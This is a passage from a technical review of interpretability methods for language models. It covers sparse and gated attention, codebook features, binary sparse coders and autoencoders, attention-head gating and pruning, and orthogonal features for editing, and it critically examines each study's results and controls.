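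Draye and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to preserve the original circuits. Their method is most useful if people run the sparse model in place of the original, because the explanation then applies to the model in use. This may be practical, since the sparse version of OLMo performed close to the original on several benchmarks. For explaining an existing model, Gao and colleagues' bridges between a sparse and a dense model are a more direct approach, though they have tried them only on small models so far.

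### Whether link-level circuits answer Meister and colleagues

The circuit results answer part of Meister and colleagues' objection. Patching a component and measuring the change in the output is a causal test, whereas Meister and colleagues mostly compared attention weights with gradients. Draye and colleagues also made every layer sparse, so less information from other tokens is mixed into a token's state before a later head reads it. The results show that a small set of links can be enough for a task.

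They don't show which input words those links depend on. Unlike SPARTAN, the language-model version penalises links within each layer and doesn't count indirect routes. Keeping only 0.22% of links can still leave many indirect routes. In GPT-2, with 4.6 links per head, 12 heads per layer and a text of 64 tokens, each token has about 0.86 links per layer. If these were spread evenly, the number of routes into a token would grow by a factor of about 1.86 per layer and exceed 1,000 after 12 layers. The number of words that reach a prediction could be much lower, since several links may join the same pair of tokens or connect a token to itself.

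A direct test would delete the words that have no open attention path to the prediction and check whether the prediction stays the same. It would also show whether influence through the softmax denominator matters in practice. Draye and colleagues' language experiments don't include such a test, so their results support sparse attention only as a guide to a model's internal connections. Sparse attention also did best in that role in Meister and colleagues' classifiers.

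### Gates that depend on the input

Heads can also become sparse without any penalty if they have an easy way to turn off. In ordinary attention, a head's weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing to contribute. Many heads put this weight on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. Such a head appears to attend strongly to that token when it may be doing almost nothing.

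Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads an alternative. They multiplied each head's output $Y$ by a sigmoid gate computed from the current token's state $X$:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and compared several kinds of gate.

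| Gate on the head's output | Average gate value | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.03 | 46.7% |
| One per coordinate | 0.116 | 5.76 | 4.8% |
| One per head | 0.172 | 5.79 | 7.3% |
| One per coordinate, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 5.80 | 30.1% |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 5.92 | 36.4% |
| One per coordinate, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 5.90 | 45.1% |

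The gates improved predictions even though nothing in the loss rewarded low gate values. The last two rows suggest that the improvement depends largely on gates responding to the input and being able to take low values. Gates that ignore the input, and gates that can't go below 0.5, keep less than half of the improvement and leave most of the attention on the first token. One gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters and works nearly as well as one per coordinate, which adds 201 million, so the extra parameters aren't the main reason for the improvement.

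Draye and colleagues' binary gates had a similar effect. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token stays high through the later layers, while in the sparse version it is close to zero from the sixth layer on. In both experiments, a gate makes it visible when a head is inactive, whereas an ordinary attention map would show a strong link to the first token.

Qiu and colleagues call their gates sparse because most of the values are close to zero, but a sigmoid gate never closes completely. The average value of 0.116 also doesn't show whether the gates are near-binary, because it could come from a few values near one and the rest near zero, or from many values around 0.1. Bengio and colleagues' target for average activity has the same limitation. Qiu and colleagues designed the gates to improve performance and didn't test whether the gated heads are easier to interpret.

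## Experiments that rebuild activations from on/off features

Unlike sigmoid gates, three other methods allow only the values 0 and 1. Each rebuilds a layer's activations as a sum of fixed vectors, with each vector either included at full strength or left out. One builds this sum into the model and retrains it, while the other two train a separate sparse coder and leave the model unchanged.

### Codebook features

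Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, replaced a layer's output $a$ with a sum of learned vectors called codes. The layer compares $a$ with every code $c_i$ in its codebook and adds up the $k$ most similar ones:

$$a \;\rightarrow\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ codes with the highest } \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}$$

This measure of similarity ignores the length of $a$, so $a$ and $3a$ produce the same output. The layer can only pass on which codes it chose. Eight codes out of 10,000 carry at most 91 bits, whereas a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers carries 16,384. In a layer with 16 attention heads, each with its own codebook, the limit is 1,456 bits, less than a tenth of what the original vector carries.

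Tamkin and colleagues insert codebooks into a trained model, after the attention heads, the MLPs or both, and then continue training the whole model, so the codes describe the altered model rather than the original. An extra loss term keeps the codes close to the activations they replace, and the straight-through estimator carries gradients past the choice of codes. The model has to adapt to the codebooks. A 410-million-parameter model with codebooks on its attention heads predicted 46% of Wikipedia tokens correctly after full training, but only 31% when the researchers froze the rest of the model and trained only the codebooks.

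### A test with known states

The researchers generated data from a machine with 100 numbered states so that they could check codes against known features. From each state, the machine moves at random to one of ten others. A four-layer transformer receives each state's number as two tokens, one per digit.

Many codes matched particular states, and they detected those states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall. Other codes fired on a particular digit after a particular state. There are 686 such combinations, although each layer's output has only 128 coordinates. When the researchers replaced the codes in the MLP layers with those for a different state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to what should follow the new state. Replacing the codes in a single layer had a much smaller effect.

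The codes are clear, but the model that contains them is the worst in the comparison. (The size of the codebooks also varies between rows.)

| Codebooks | Loss | Valid transitions in generated text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.179 | 96.8% |
| Attention only, k = 1 | 1.180 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 1 (the model analysed) | 1.269 | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 4 | 1.204 | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 16 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
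| Attention and MLP, k = 128 | 1.178 | 95.8% |

The next state is random, so even a perfect model would have a loss of about ½ ln 10, or 1.15. This makes the difference in loss look less important than it is. With codebooks on every layer, the model needs many active codes to match the ordinary model, and a state no longer has to correspond to a single code.

Even when only one code was active at a time, several states often shared a code in the later layers. These states tended to have similar next tokens, so merging them did little harm to the model's performance. Tamkin and colleagues argue that an on/off code avoids the ambiguity of graded values because it can hold only one bit, but that bit can still stand for several things.

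### Language models and steering

The 410-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.74 with eight active codes per head and 2.41 without codebooks. A model with 160 million parameters has a loss of 2.72, so adding the codebooks raises the loss about as much as making the model 60% smaller. MLPs are harder to replace with codes. With 100 codes per MLP, the loss is 3.03. Splitting each MLP's output into 16 pieces, with 64 active codes for each, lowers the loss to 2.57, but each MLP then has 1,024 active codes per token, as many as its output has coordinates.

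The researchers found codes for months, names starting with "B" and fighting. Measured against hand-written text patterns, these codes were over 30% more precise than the best neurons. But the researchers chose codes that looked easy to describe, so the comparison is weak evidence about a typical code. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, a few codes fired extremely often, while most hardly fired at all.

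To steer the model, they looked for codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in some text and seemed to represent its topic. They then switched these codes on at every token the model generated. The table shows how often the output mentioned the topic.

| Topic | No steering | One of eight codes replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
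| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

This is good evidence that the codes affect what the model writes about, though the measure is crude because any text containing "game" counted as about video games. In the last column, replacing all eight codes with copies of one code does more than turn that code on. It adds the code at eight times its normal strength, which never happens when the model runs normally. On the children's stories, replacing one code per head was enough to raise seven topics to between 65% and 100%.

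Later methods use codebooks to sort a model's token representations into concepts. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) does this across layers. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) assigns each token to its nearest code and treats the tokens that share a code as a concept.

### Binary sparse coders

Quirke and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained sparse coders whose features are 0 or 1. Most of their results are for transcoders with an added linear path, which they call skip-transcoders. The binary version estimates an MLP's output from its input $x$:

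$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{Binarise}\big[\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Binarise turns every positive value into 1. Training uses a straight-through estimator for this step, with a sigmoid as the smooth substitute. The term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ still takes continuous values, so the on/off features only have to supply what a linear function of the input can't. The variant with Gumbel-softmax gradients replaces TopK with GroupMax, which selects one feature per group.

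The researchers trained coders on two small open language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. On the smaller model, the binary features' average fuzzing scores matched or beat those of graded features at every layer and every K. However, replacing part of the model with a binary coder raised its loss more than replacing it with a graded one. When the researchers weighted each feature by its firing rate, the binary features also lost their advantage and often scored lower than the graded ones.

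The reason is a group of very frequent features. In layer 9, the most frequent binary feature fires on more than half of all tokens, and its examples have nothing obvious in common. No feature of the graded coder fires on more than 10% of tokens.

The larger model gives a different result:

| Score on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by firing rate | 0.801 | 0.658 |
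| Detection, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by firing rate | 0.702 | 0.670 |

On the larger model, the binary features score higher even after weighting. Quirke and colleagues ran this comparison only once, whereas they trained three coders per setting on the smaller model. Their overall conclusion matches the smaller model's results.

The weighted scores also depend heavily on which 100 features per layer were sampled. With K = 32, a feature that fires on half of all tokens accounts for only 1 in 64 firings. But when tens of thousands of features share 32 firings per token, a typical one fires on 0.1% of tokens or less. If a sample of 100 included the frequent feature, that feature would get about five times the combined weight of the other 99. Scoring all of the frequent features and a sample of the rest, then weighting each group by its share of all firings, would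 give a much steadier figure.

### What binary features are good at detecting

Quirke and colleagues also tested the coders with sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect a known concept from a few features. They write that binary coders did worse than graded ones before fine-tuning and better afterwards, but this doesn't match the results in their table.

| Layer | Graded | Binary | Binary with Gumbel-softmax | Graded, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
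|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

The plain binary coder trails only at layer 0, both before and after fine-tuning, and is ahead at the other three layers. The Gumbel-softmax version does at least as well in every comparison. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between the three training runs, but there is no sign that binary features do worse overall. They may suit this test because it measures whether a concept is present, not how strongly.

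### Where the information about strength goes

Quirke and colleagues observed that graded features are often easy to interpret only when they fire strongly. One of their features fires on the documentation of Python functions in the top 70% of its range, and on unrelated, non-code text below that. Binarising removes the distinction between strong and weak firings, but training still rewards the coder for reproducing the information those strengths carried. They suggest that the coder uses the very frequent features to do this, which would move the part that was hard to interpret from the weak activations into separate features. They conclude that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove, though they say they can't prove it.

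This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the coder doesn't always need frequent features to make up for lost information about strength. A feature that corrects the strength of a single rare concept is itself rare. A frequent feature could arise if the coder uses the same feature to correct the strength of many concepts.

A frequent feature could also arise from a single quantity that is present on nearly every token. Suppose the quantity takes whole-number values from 0 to 4 equally often. A binary coder can represent it exactly with four features of equal length. These fire when the value is at least 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, which happens on 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of tokens. The first two fire on most tokens, and their examples would look like a random mix of text, although each feature has one precise meaning.

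Quantities like this exist in language models. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features of graded autoencoders that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Some track the position in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, and others affect how uncertain the model's predictions are. Many come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a feature can't be negative and so it takes two to cover both halves of a line. When the researchers removed the directions of these features from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder, almost no frequent features appeared. Removing the directions of the same number of rarer features didn't have this effect. The frequent features therefore reflect something in the model and not just a flaw in autoencoder training.

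Sun and colleagues didn't study binary coders. In a skip-transcoder, the linear path can already carry some of these quantities, so they are less likely to account for all the frequent features. One could check whether a frequent binary feature follows a single quantity across all texts or, as Quirke and colleagues' explanation requires, predicts the strengths of many unrelated features in a graded coder.

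Per firing, a feature with a poor description usually matters as much to the model as one with a fairly good description. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of one binary transcoder by fuzzing score, divided them into bins with about the same number of firings, and set the features in each bin to zero, one bin at a time. This raised the model's loss by about the same amount for nearly every bin, except for two bins with very high scores, which raised it more. The test may overstate the importance of the most frequent features, because setting a feature that is usually on to zero also shifts the layer's average output.

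### An autoencoder trained for low entropy

Cho, Yang and colleagues, in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, try to prevent frequent features during training. Their autoencoder turns a hidden state $h$ into zeros and ones with a simple step:

$$h_B = \mathrm{step}(h\,W_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = h_B W_{\text{out}} + b$$

It has no TopK rule, so any number of features can be on at once. Instead, it adds two penalties, which it calculates over a minibatch of 512 hidden states:

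$$\mathcal{L} = \text{reconstruction error} + \alpha_e \sum_i H(p_i) + \alpha_c \sum_{i \neq j} |\mathrm{cov}_{ij}|$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the minibatch on which feature $i$ is on, and $H$ is an entropy, which is zero if the feature is always off or always on. The other penalty discourages features from varying together. Both penalties depend on how features behave across many tokens, whereas TopK limits how many features are active on each token.

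To compare their features with those of other autoencoders, Cho and colleagues needed a strength for each one, which a binary feature doesn't have. They use what they call burstiness, $\beta = \log_2|h_B - p|$, which is high when a feature does something unusual for it:

| Firing rate | Burstiness when on | Burstiness when off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.001 | −10 |
| 10% | −0.15 | −3.3 |
| 50% | −1 | −1 |
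| 90% | −3.3 | −0.15 |

On each token, the ten features with the highest burstiness count as active. For the ordinary autoencoders, the ten features with the largest activations count as active. A language model (GPT-4.1-mini in the table below) then describes each feature from five tokens on which it counts as active, and judges whether the description fits up to eight more.

| Model and layer | Interpretable features, binary | Interpretable features, TopK | Mean score, binary | Mean score, TopK |
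|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 5 | 2,249 | 2,614 | 0.422 | 0.439 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 9 | 3,370 | 2,389 | 0.370 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 11 | 3,882 | 2,540 | 0.360 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 14 | 3,963 | 1,900 | 0.324 | 0.389 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, layer 20 | 5,956 | 2,286 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

The binary autoencoder finds more interpretable features at every layer except layer 5, but its mean score is always lower. The criterion for "interpretable" is lenient, since a feature qualifies if the judge accepts its description for just one token. If the judge accepted meaningless descriptions 10% of the time, a feature with such a description would have a 57% chance of qualifying after eight tokens. The test also uses no tokens on which the feature is inactive, so it doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad.

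Cho and colleagues attribute the lower mean to features that are hard to put into words, such as one that fires on word pieces ending in "em". With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the binary autoencoder's mean at layer 11 rises to 0.574 if they keep only its best 3,500 features, compared with 0.452 for all the TopK features. But leaving out TopK's zero-scoring features as well raises its mean to about 0.575 across the remaining 2,684. On this fairer comparison, the binary autoencoder still has an advantage on this test, with about 30% more features of the same average quality, but this is smaller than the 53% gap in the table.

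The binary autoencoder's reconstruction error is about 1.3 to 2 times that of TopK at all five layers. TopK had this lower error with only 15 active features per token, while the binary autoencoder had no limit, so the two weren't compared at equal sparsity.

Cho and colleagues also tested steering on movie reviews. They averaged each feature's activation over 512 prompts with eight solved examples and over 512 prompts with none, kept the 256 features whose averages differed most, and added the resulting vector to the model's state at layer 11. This improved the model's accuracy on prompts without examples more than vectors from the other autoencoders did. The intervention wasn't on/off, because the differences between averages are fractions. It also combined 256 features, so the result can't confirm what any one of them means.

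### Why the two methods disagree about frequent features

Quirke and colleagues found that binarising creates very frequent features, while Cho and colleagues report no such features among their binary ones. The entropy penalty, the measure of frequency and the scoring could each contribute to the difference.

The penalty probably pushes firing rates below 50% down and rates above 50% up, because the entropy of an on/off feature is highest at 50%. The formula in the paper omits one of the two terms in the usual expression, so it peaks at 37% instead. The researchers may have used the full expression, though, because they measured close to one bit per flip on data made from independent coin flips, and the paper's formula would give half a bit for a fair flip.

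Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed frequent features from graded autoencoders by penalising high firing rates. Scores weighted by firing rate tended to improve, and the reconstruction was only slightly worse. But the researchers warn that the penalty may just split each frequent feature into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret.

The measure of frequency alone could produce the difference. A binary feature that is on for half of all tokens has a burstiness of −1 whether it is on or off. If at least ten rarer features are on for each token, it never reaches the top ten and counts as inactive on every token. A feature that is on for 90% of tokens counts as active only when it is off. If the paper's plots of activation frequency use this ranking, they would show few frequent features even if the autoencoder had many. According to an appendix, both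 burstiness and the training method suppress dense activations. A plot of how often each feature equals 1 would show whether the measure accounts for the difference.

Ranking by burstiness should also increase the number of features that count as active, because it fills the ten places on each token with the rarest features that are on. The choice of ranking clearly affects this number in ordinary autoencoders. When Cho and colleagues rescaled a ReLU autoencoder's activations before ranking them, without changing the autoencoder itself, the number of active features rose from 1,914 to 3,161 at layer 9 and fell from 2,065 to 744 at layer 11. Ranking the TopK autoencoder's on/off pattern by burstiness would make the comparison fairer.

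Cho and colleagues' scoring gives every feature equal weight. This can't explain why frequent features are missing, but it would make them less noticeable. Quirke and colleagues' binary coders also look best when every feature counts equally. The two studies differ in other ways, including the models they use and the part of the layer they reconstruct. The evidence so far therefore doesn't show that an entropy penalty solves the problem Quirke and colleagues found.

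### Graded quantities in a 0/1 code

Cho and colleagues accept that a single bit can't represent a continuous attribute such as colour, and they expect their autoencoder to split such an attribute across several features. They suggest this may be why the number of binary features grows in later layers while the number of TopK features does not.

Their experiment with "more-bit decoding" supports this. It groups $C$ binary values and turns them into one number before decoding:

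$$h_R = \frac{1}{2^C - 1}\sum_{j=0}^{C-1} 2^j\, h_{B,j}$$

At layer 11, the researchers varied the number of bits per feature while keeping the number of decoded features fixed. With two bits, a feature can be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1.

| Bits per feature | Reconstruction error | Interpretable features | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 3,882 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 2,951 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 2,170 | 0.391 |
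| 4 | 0.0066 | 2,029 | 0.376 |

The second bit provides three-quarters of the total reduction in error, so a few levels of strength seem to be enough for most purposes. The number of interpretable features falls by almost half, to below the TopK autoencoder's 2,540, while the mean score barely changes. Many of the extra binary features may therefore have been different levels of the same quantity, in which case a higher feature count doesn't mean the autoencoder has found more concepts.

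Codebooks have the same difficulty expressing degrees. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a model could do so by activating several codes at once, using codes on nearby tokens, or having a different code for each level. These options keep each code on/off but lengthen the explanation, because a reader has to know which codes belong together. A graded feature needs one label and an account of what its strength means, as do the components of Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models that are hard to binarise.

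Quirke and colleagues don't recommend binary coders for most purposes. They propose coders with both binary and continuous features, because some concepts are naturally on or off and others come in degrees. The number of binary features would be learned during training.

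## Switching heads and features on and off

Codebook features and binary autoencoders were built mainly to make activations easier to interpret, and researchers later steered models with them as a check. Other researchers edit the model from the start. They switch off attention heads to find which ones a task depends on, or to stop a model from repeating its training data, and they swap one feature for another to change a single concept. The gates that switch heads on and off are usually the same for every input, so they don't make the heads' outputs binary.

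### Pruning heads in translation models

Voita and colleagues began with a translation model whose encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, has 48 heads. Some heads had recognisable functions. Several put their largest attention weight on a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time, others linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one attended to the rarest words in the sentence. They then put a hard concrete gate on every encoder head and continued training with a penalty on open gates.

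On English–Russian film subtitles, the model lost only 0.25 BLEU with 4 encoder heads left. On a harder set of texts with longer sentences, it lost 0.15 BLEU with 10 left. The table shows the results of gating all 144 heads in the model on the harder texts.

| Heads left | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch with those heads |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 29.6 | – |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
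| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

Pruning removed the heads with recognisable functions last, and a model with 17 encoder heads still performed all of those functions. When fewer heads remained, heads that had only tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. Stronger pruning therefore left fewer heads to explain, but some of them had more functions. The encoder's weights also kept changing during pruning, so the result shows how few heads a retrained model needs, which may be fewer than the original model used.

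General language models gave a very different result. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) trained the same kind of gate on GPT-Neo 2.7B and BLOOM 3B, which can translate when the prompt includes example translations. The gates switched off only about 10% of the heads, and no small group of specialized heads emerged. Sia and colleagues suggest that the training data, the architecture or the lack of specific training for translation may explain the difference. The method may also contribute, because they describe training only the gates, so the remaining heads could not adapt to replace the ones switched off. The 10% figure also comes from a single penalty strength.

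### Causal head gating

An open gate is ambiguous. The task may need the head, or closing the gate may make no difference, in which case nothing pushed it either way. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, separate the two cases by fitting the gates twice, with opposite pressures. They freeze the model, multiply each head's output by a gate $G_{l,h}$ between 0 and 1, and minimise

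$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the task's answers. The second pulls every gate in the same direction, through a clipped version of its sigmoid's input. The first fit uses $\lambda = 0$, and two further fits start from the resulting gates. One uses a positive $\lambda$, which pulls the gates towards 1 and gives $G^+$. The other uses a negative $\lambda$, which pulls them towards 0 and gives $G^-$. Because these two fits have the same starting point, differences between them should come from the pull rather than chance.

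| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: the task needs it | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering: it harms the task | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant: it makes little difference | High | Low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ |

For example, a head with $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.05$ has an irrelevance score of 0.90. The strength of the pull affects which heads count as irrelevant. A head that helps slightly will still close if the pull outweighs its benefit, so "irrelevant" includes some heads with small effects.

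Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using ten random seeds per task. In the table, a head counts as facilitating if its score is at least 0.5. The ranges cover the four models.

| Task | Facilitating, on average | Facilitating with every seed | Facilitating with at least one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
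| Mathematics | 52.6% | 18–38% | 74–81% |

If heads had fixed roles in syntax, all three columns would show about 26%. If each run picked a quarter of the heads at random, almost none would appear in every run and about 95% would appear in at least one. The measured figures are closer to the random case. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. One fitted mask therefore identifies a set of heads that is sufficient for the task, but the full model may rely on a different set.

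To check the scores, they switched heads off one after another within the $G^+$ mask. Removing facilitating heads made the correct answer less likely, removing interfering heads made it more likely, and removing irrelevant heads changed little. These results confirm the heads' roles within the mask that produced them, but don't show that the heads have the same roles in the ungated model.

Researchers used a contrastive version to look for heads that a model needs for one form of a task but not another. They presented each of six simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, using either ten examples or an instruction. They fitted one mask on five of the tasks, rewarding good predictions in one format and bad predictions in the other, and tested it on the sixth.

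When the sixth task was forming plurals, a mask that kept the example format lowered accuracy with examples from 98% to 92%, and accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%. The mask that kept the instruction format removed the ability to learn from examples, but it also cut accuracy with instructions to 21%. Performance in the retained format was largely preserved on three of the six tasks when that format was instructions, and on four when it was examples. Some heads seem to serve only one format, but the separation is incomplete.

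*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) extends the method to MLP layers and uses it to study why ten models answer questions instead of declining. Gating a whole MLP layer gives no information about the neurons inside it.

### From head roles to edits

In October 2026, Ren, Li and colleagues used these roles to make models less overconfident (*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*). They fitted gates separately on confident errors and on confident correct answers, usually with fewer than 50 questions in all. They then switched off about six to eight heads that supported the errors or didn't support the correct answers.

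On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the edited Llama 3.1 8B was 61.2% accurate, with an average gap of 0.049 between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling, which rescales confidence without changing the answers, gave 60.1% and 0.057. The improvement is small, and the edited model's accuracy had a spread of 6 percentage points.

The controls are harder to interpret. Random masks described as matched for size cut accuracy to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Removing six to eight random heads from the model's 1,024 is unlikely to lower accuracy that much. The random masks were probably the size of a much larger mask in the same comparison, in which case they aren't a control for the final edit.

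Another mask removed heads labelled "interfering" on confident correct answers, and accuracy fell to 43%. Ren and colleagues give that label to heads that close under pressure to close and stay open under pressure to stay open. Nam and colleagues call such heads irrelevant, and use "interfering" for heads whose removal should help. The result suggests that even if heads look dispensable on a few dozen questions, removing them all together can greatly reduce accuracy on the rest of the test.

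### Pruning heads to reduce memorisation

Language models can repeat passages from their training data word for word. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) tested whether removing heads that a model doesn't need for ordinary text would reduce this. Each head has a gate that is exactly 0 or 1, trained with a straight-through estimator while the model's weights stay frozen. The loss penalises open gates and any rise in the language-modelling loss above that of the full model.

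A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given its first $k$ tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, reproduced the following $k$ tokens exactly. The table shows results for $k = 32$, with gates fitted on Wikipedia text from the WikiText benchmark. The random control removes the same number of heads, chosen at random, and averages the results over five such choices.

| | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
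|---|---|---|---|
| Heads left | 471 of 1,200 | 628 of 1,024 | 650 of 1,024 |
| Perplexity, full model | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| Perplexity, chosen heads removed | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
| Perplexity, random heads removed | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |
| Sequences reproduced, full model | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Sequences reproduced, chosen heads removed | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| Sequences reproduced, random heads removed | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |

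Removing heads at random suppressed memorised text about as well as the learned gates did in GPT-2 XL, and nearly as well in the other two models. The main advantage of choosing heads with the gates is that the model can still predict Wikipedia text. That may be useful in practice, but it gives little reason to think the chosen heads store memorised passages.

The full model reproduces every test sequence, so a disturbance can lower the count but not raise it. Small disturbances can lower it a lot, because a single changed token breaks a 32-token match. If the edit changed each token independently with a probability of 7.4%, only 8.5% of the sequences would still match, the same share as in GPT-2 XL. A stronger control would disturb the model in another way, such as by adding noise to its weights, and compare the counts at equal perplexity.

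The evidence that the models remain useful is narrow, because the researchers report each mask's performance only on the benchmark used to fit it. Perplexity lower than the full model's suggests that the masks partly adapt the models to Wikipedia. Gates fitted on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, removed fewer heads and reduced memorisation by 64% to 80% at $k = 32$. For GPT-2 XL, the random control has identical memorisation counts in both experiments, although one removed 729 heads and the other 558, so at least one set of counts is probably wrong.

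Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also found a link between memorisation and nearly binary attention. In the full models, heads put more than 95% of their weight on a single token 1.4 to 1.8 times as often in memorised text as in other text. After pruning, this gap narrowed, and the margin between the models' top predicted token and the runner-up roughly halved on memorised text. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Memorised text is easier for the model to predict, and they didn't compare it with equally predictable text that the model hadn't memorised.

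### Features that can be changed separately

Because of interference between overlapping features, editing one also changes the readings of others. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.3, adding 10 along the first raises the reading along the second by 3. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to reduce this interference by training the directions to be almost perpendicular. The paper first appeared in February 2026 as *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*.

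They consider a model with $d$ features, of which $K$ are active at a time, each with variance $\sigma^2$. An edit adds $\delta$ to one feature. Under some further assumptions, the average squared difference between the ideal and actual outputs is at most

$$\tfrac12 \lVert A \rVert^2 (d-1)\,\mu\,(K\sigma^2 + \delta^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the average squared dot product between two different directions and $\lVert A \rVert$ measures how strongly features affect the output. Sparsity makes $K$ small and so reduces the interference that exists before the edit. It does nothing to the $\delta^2$ term, which depends on the size of the edit and on the overlap. Sparse features are therefore not automatically separate.

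Training can reduce the overlap only so far. The experiments use 65,536 features in Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Even the best possible arrangement of these features has a typical dot product of about 0.02, and $(d-1)\mu$ is at least 27. So although the bound explains why less overlap should help, it can't guarantee a clean edit.

Miller and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with $K = 20$ and a penalty on overlap, fixed its output directions, and inserted it halfway through the model, so that everything passing that point goes through the autoencoder. They then fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical problems. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, had earlier used a similar constraint to stop features from merging or absorbing one another, but Miller and colleagues also adapted the language model.

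The main test used 12 features for male first names and 30 word problems. Whenever one name's feature was active, the researchers turned it off and turned on another's, for a total of 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without a penalty, while accuracy on the problems stayed about the same. In another example, they replaced the "Mike" feature with one that fires on aquariums, and the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still got the right answer.

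This is good evidence that the penalised features are easier to swap, but it is less clear that the side effects shrank. The share of the original wording that survived the edit, one measure of side effects, was 76.3% without a penalty, 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties, and 77.3% with the strongest. A second measure, based on which features were active, also worsened before improving as the penalty increased. The researchers trained only one autoencoder per penalty in this comparison, so differences between training runs could explain such small changes. The problems are also an easy test, because a character's name doesn't affect the arithmetic.

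The researchers used a fixed "on" value of 200 for the edits, chosen after trying values from 10 to 500. Miller and colleagues point out that graded features have no natural "on" value. Binary features do, so binary sparse coders would remove the need to choose one, but the directions would still overlap.

### Targeted edits in dense models

Ordinary neurons may already be good enough for some edits, though the evidence here comes from detecting properties of text, which is easier than changing them. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how well single neurons and single transcoder features detect known properties, using 113 tasks and eight models. Neurons did at least as well in every model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, neurons averaged 0.856 and transcoder features 0.845 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, neurons averaged 0.851 and transcoder features 0.780.

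A small exploratory project on Gemma 2 2B, which took about 20 hours, went on to edits. It compared the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with a version about San Francisco. Each neuron's score was

$$\delta_i \times \frac{\partial}{\partial a_i}\big(\text{score of "Sacramento"} - \text{score of "Austin"}\big)$$

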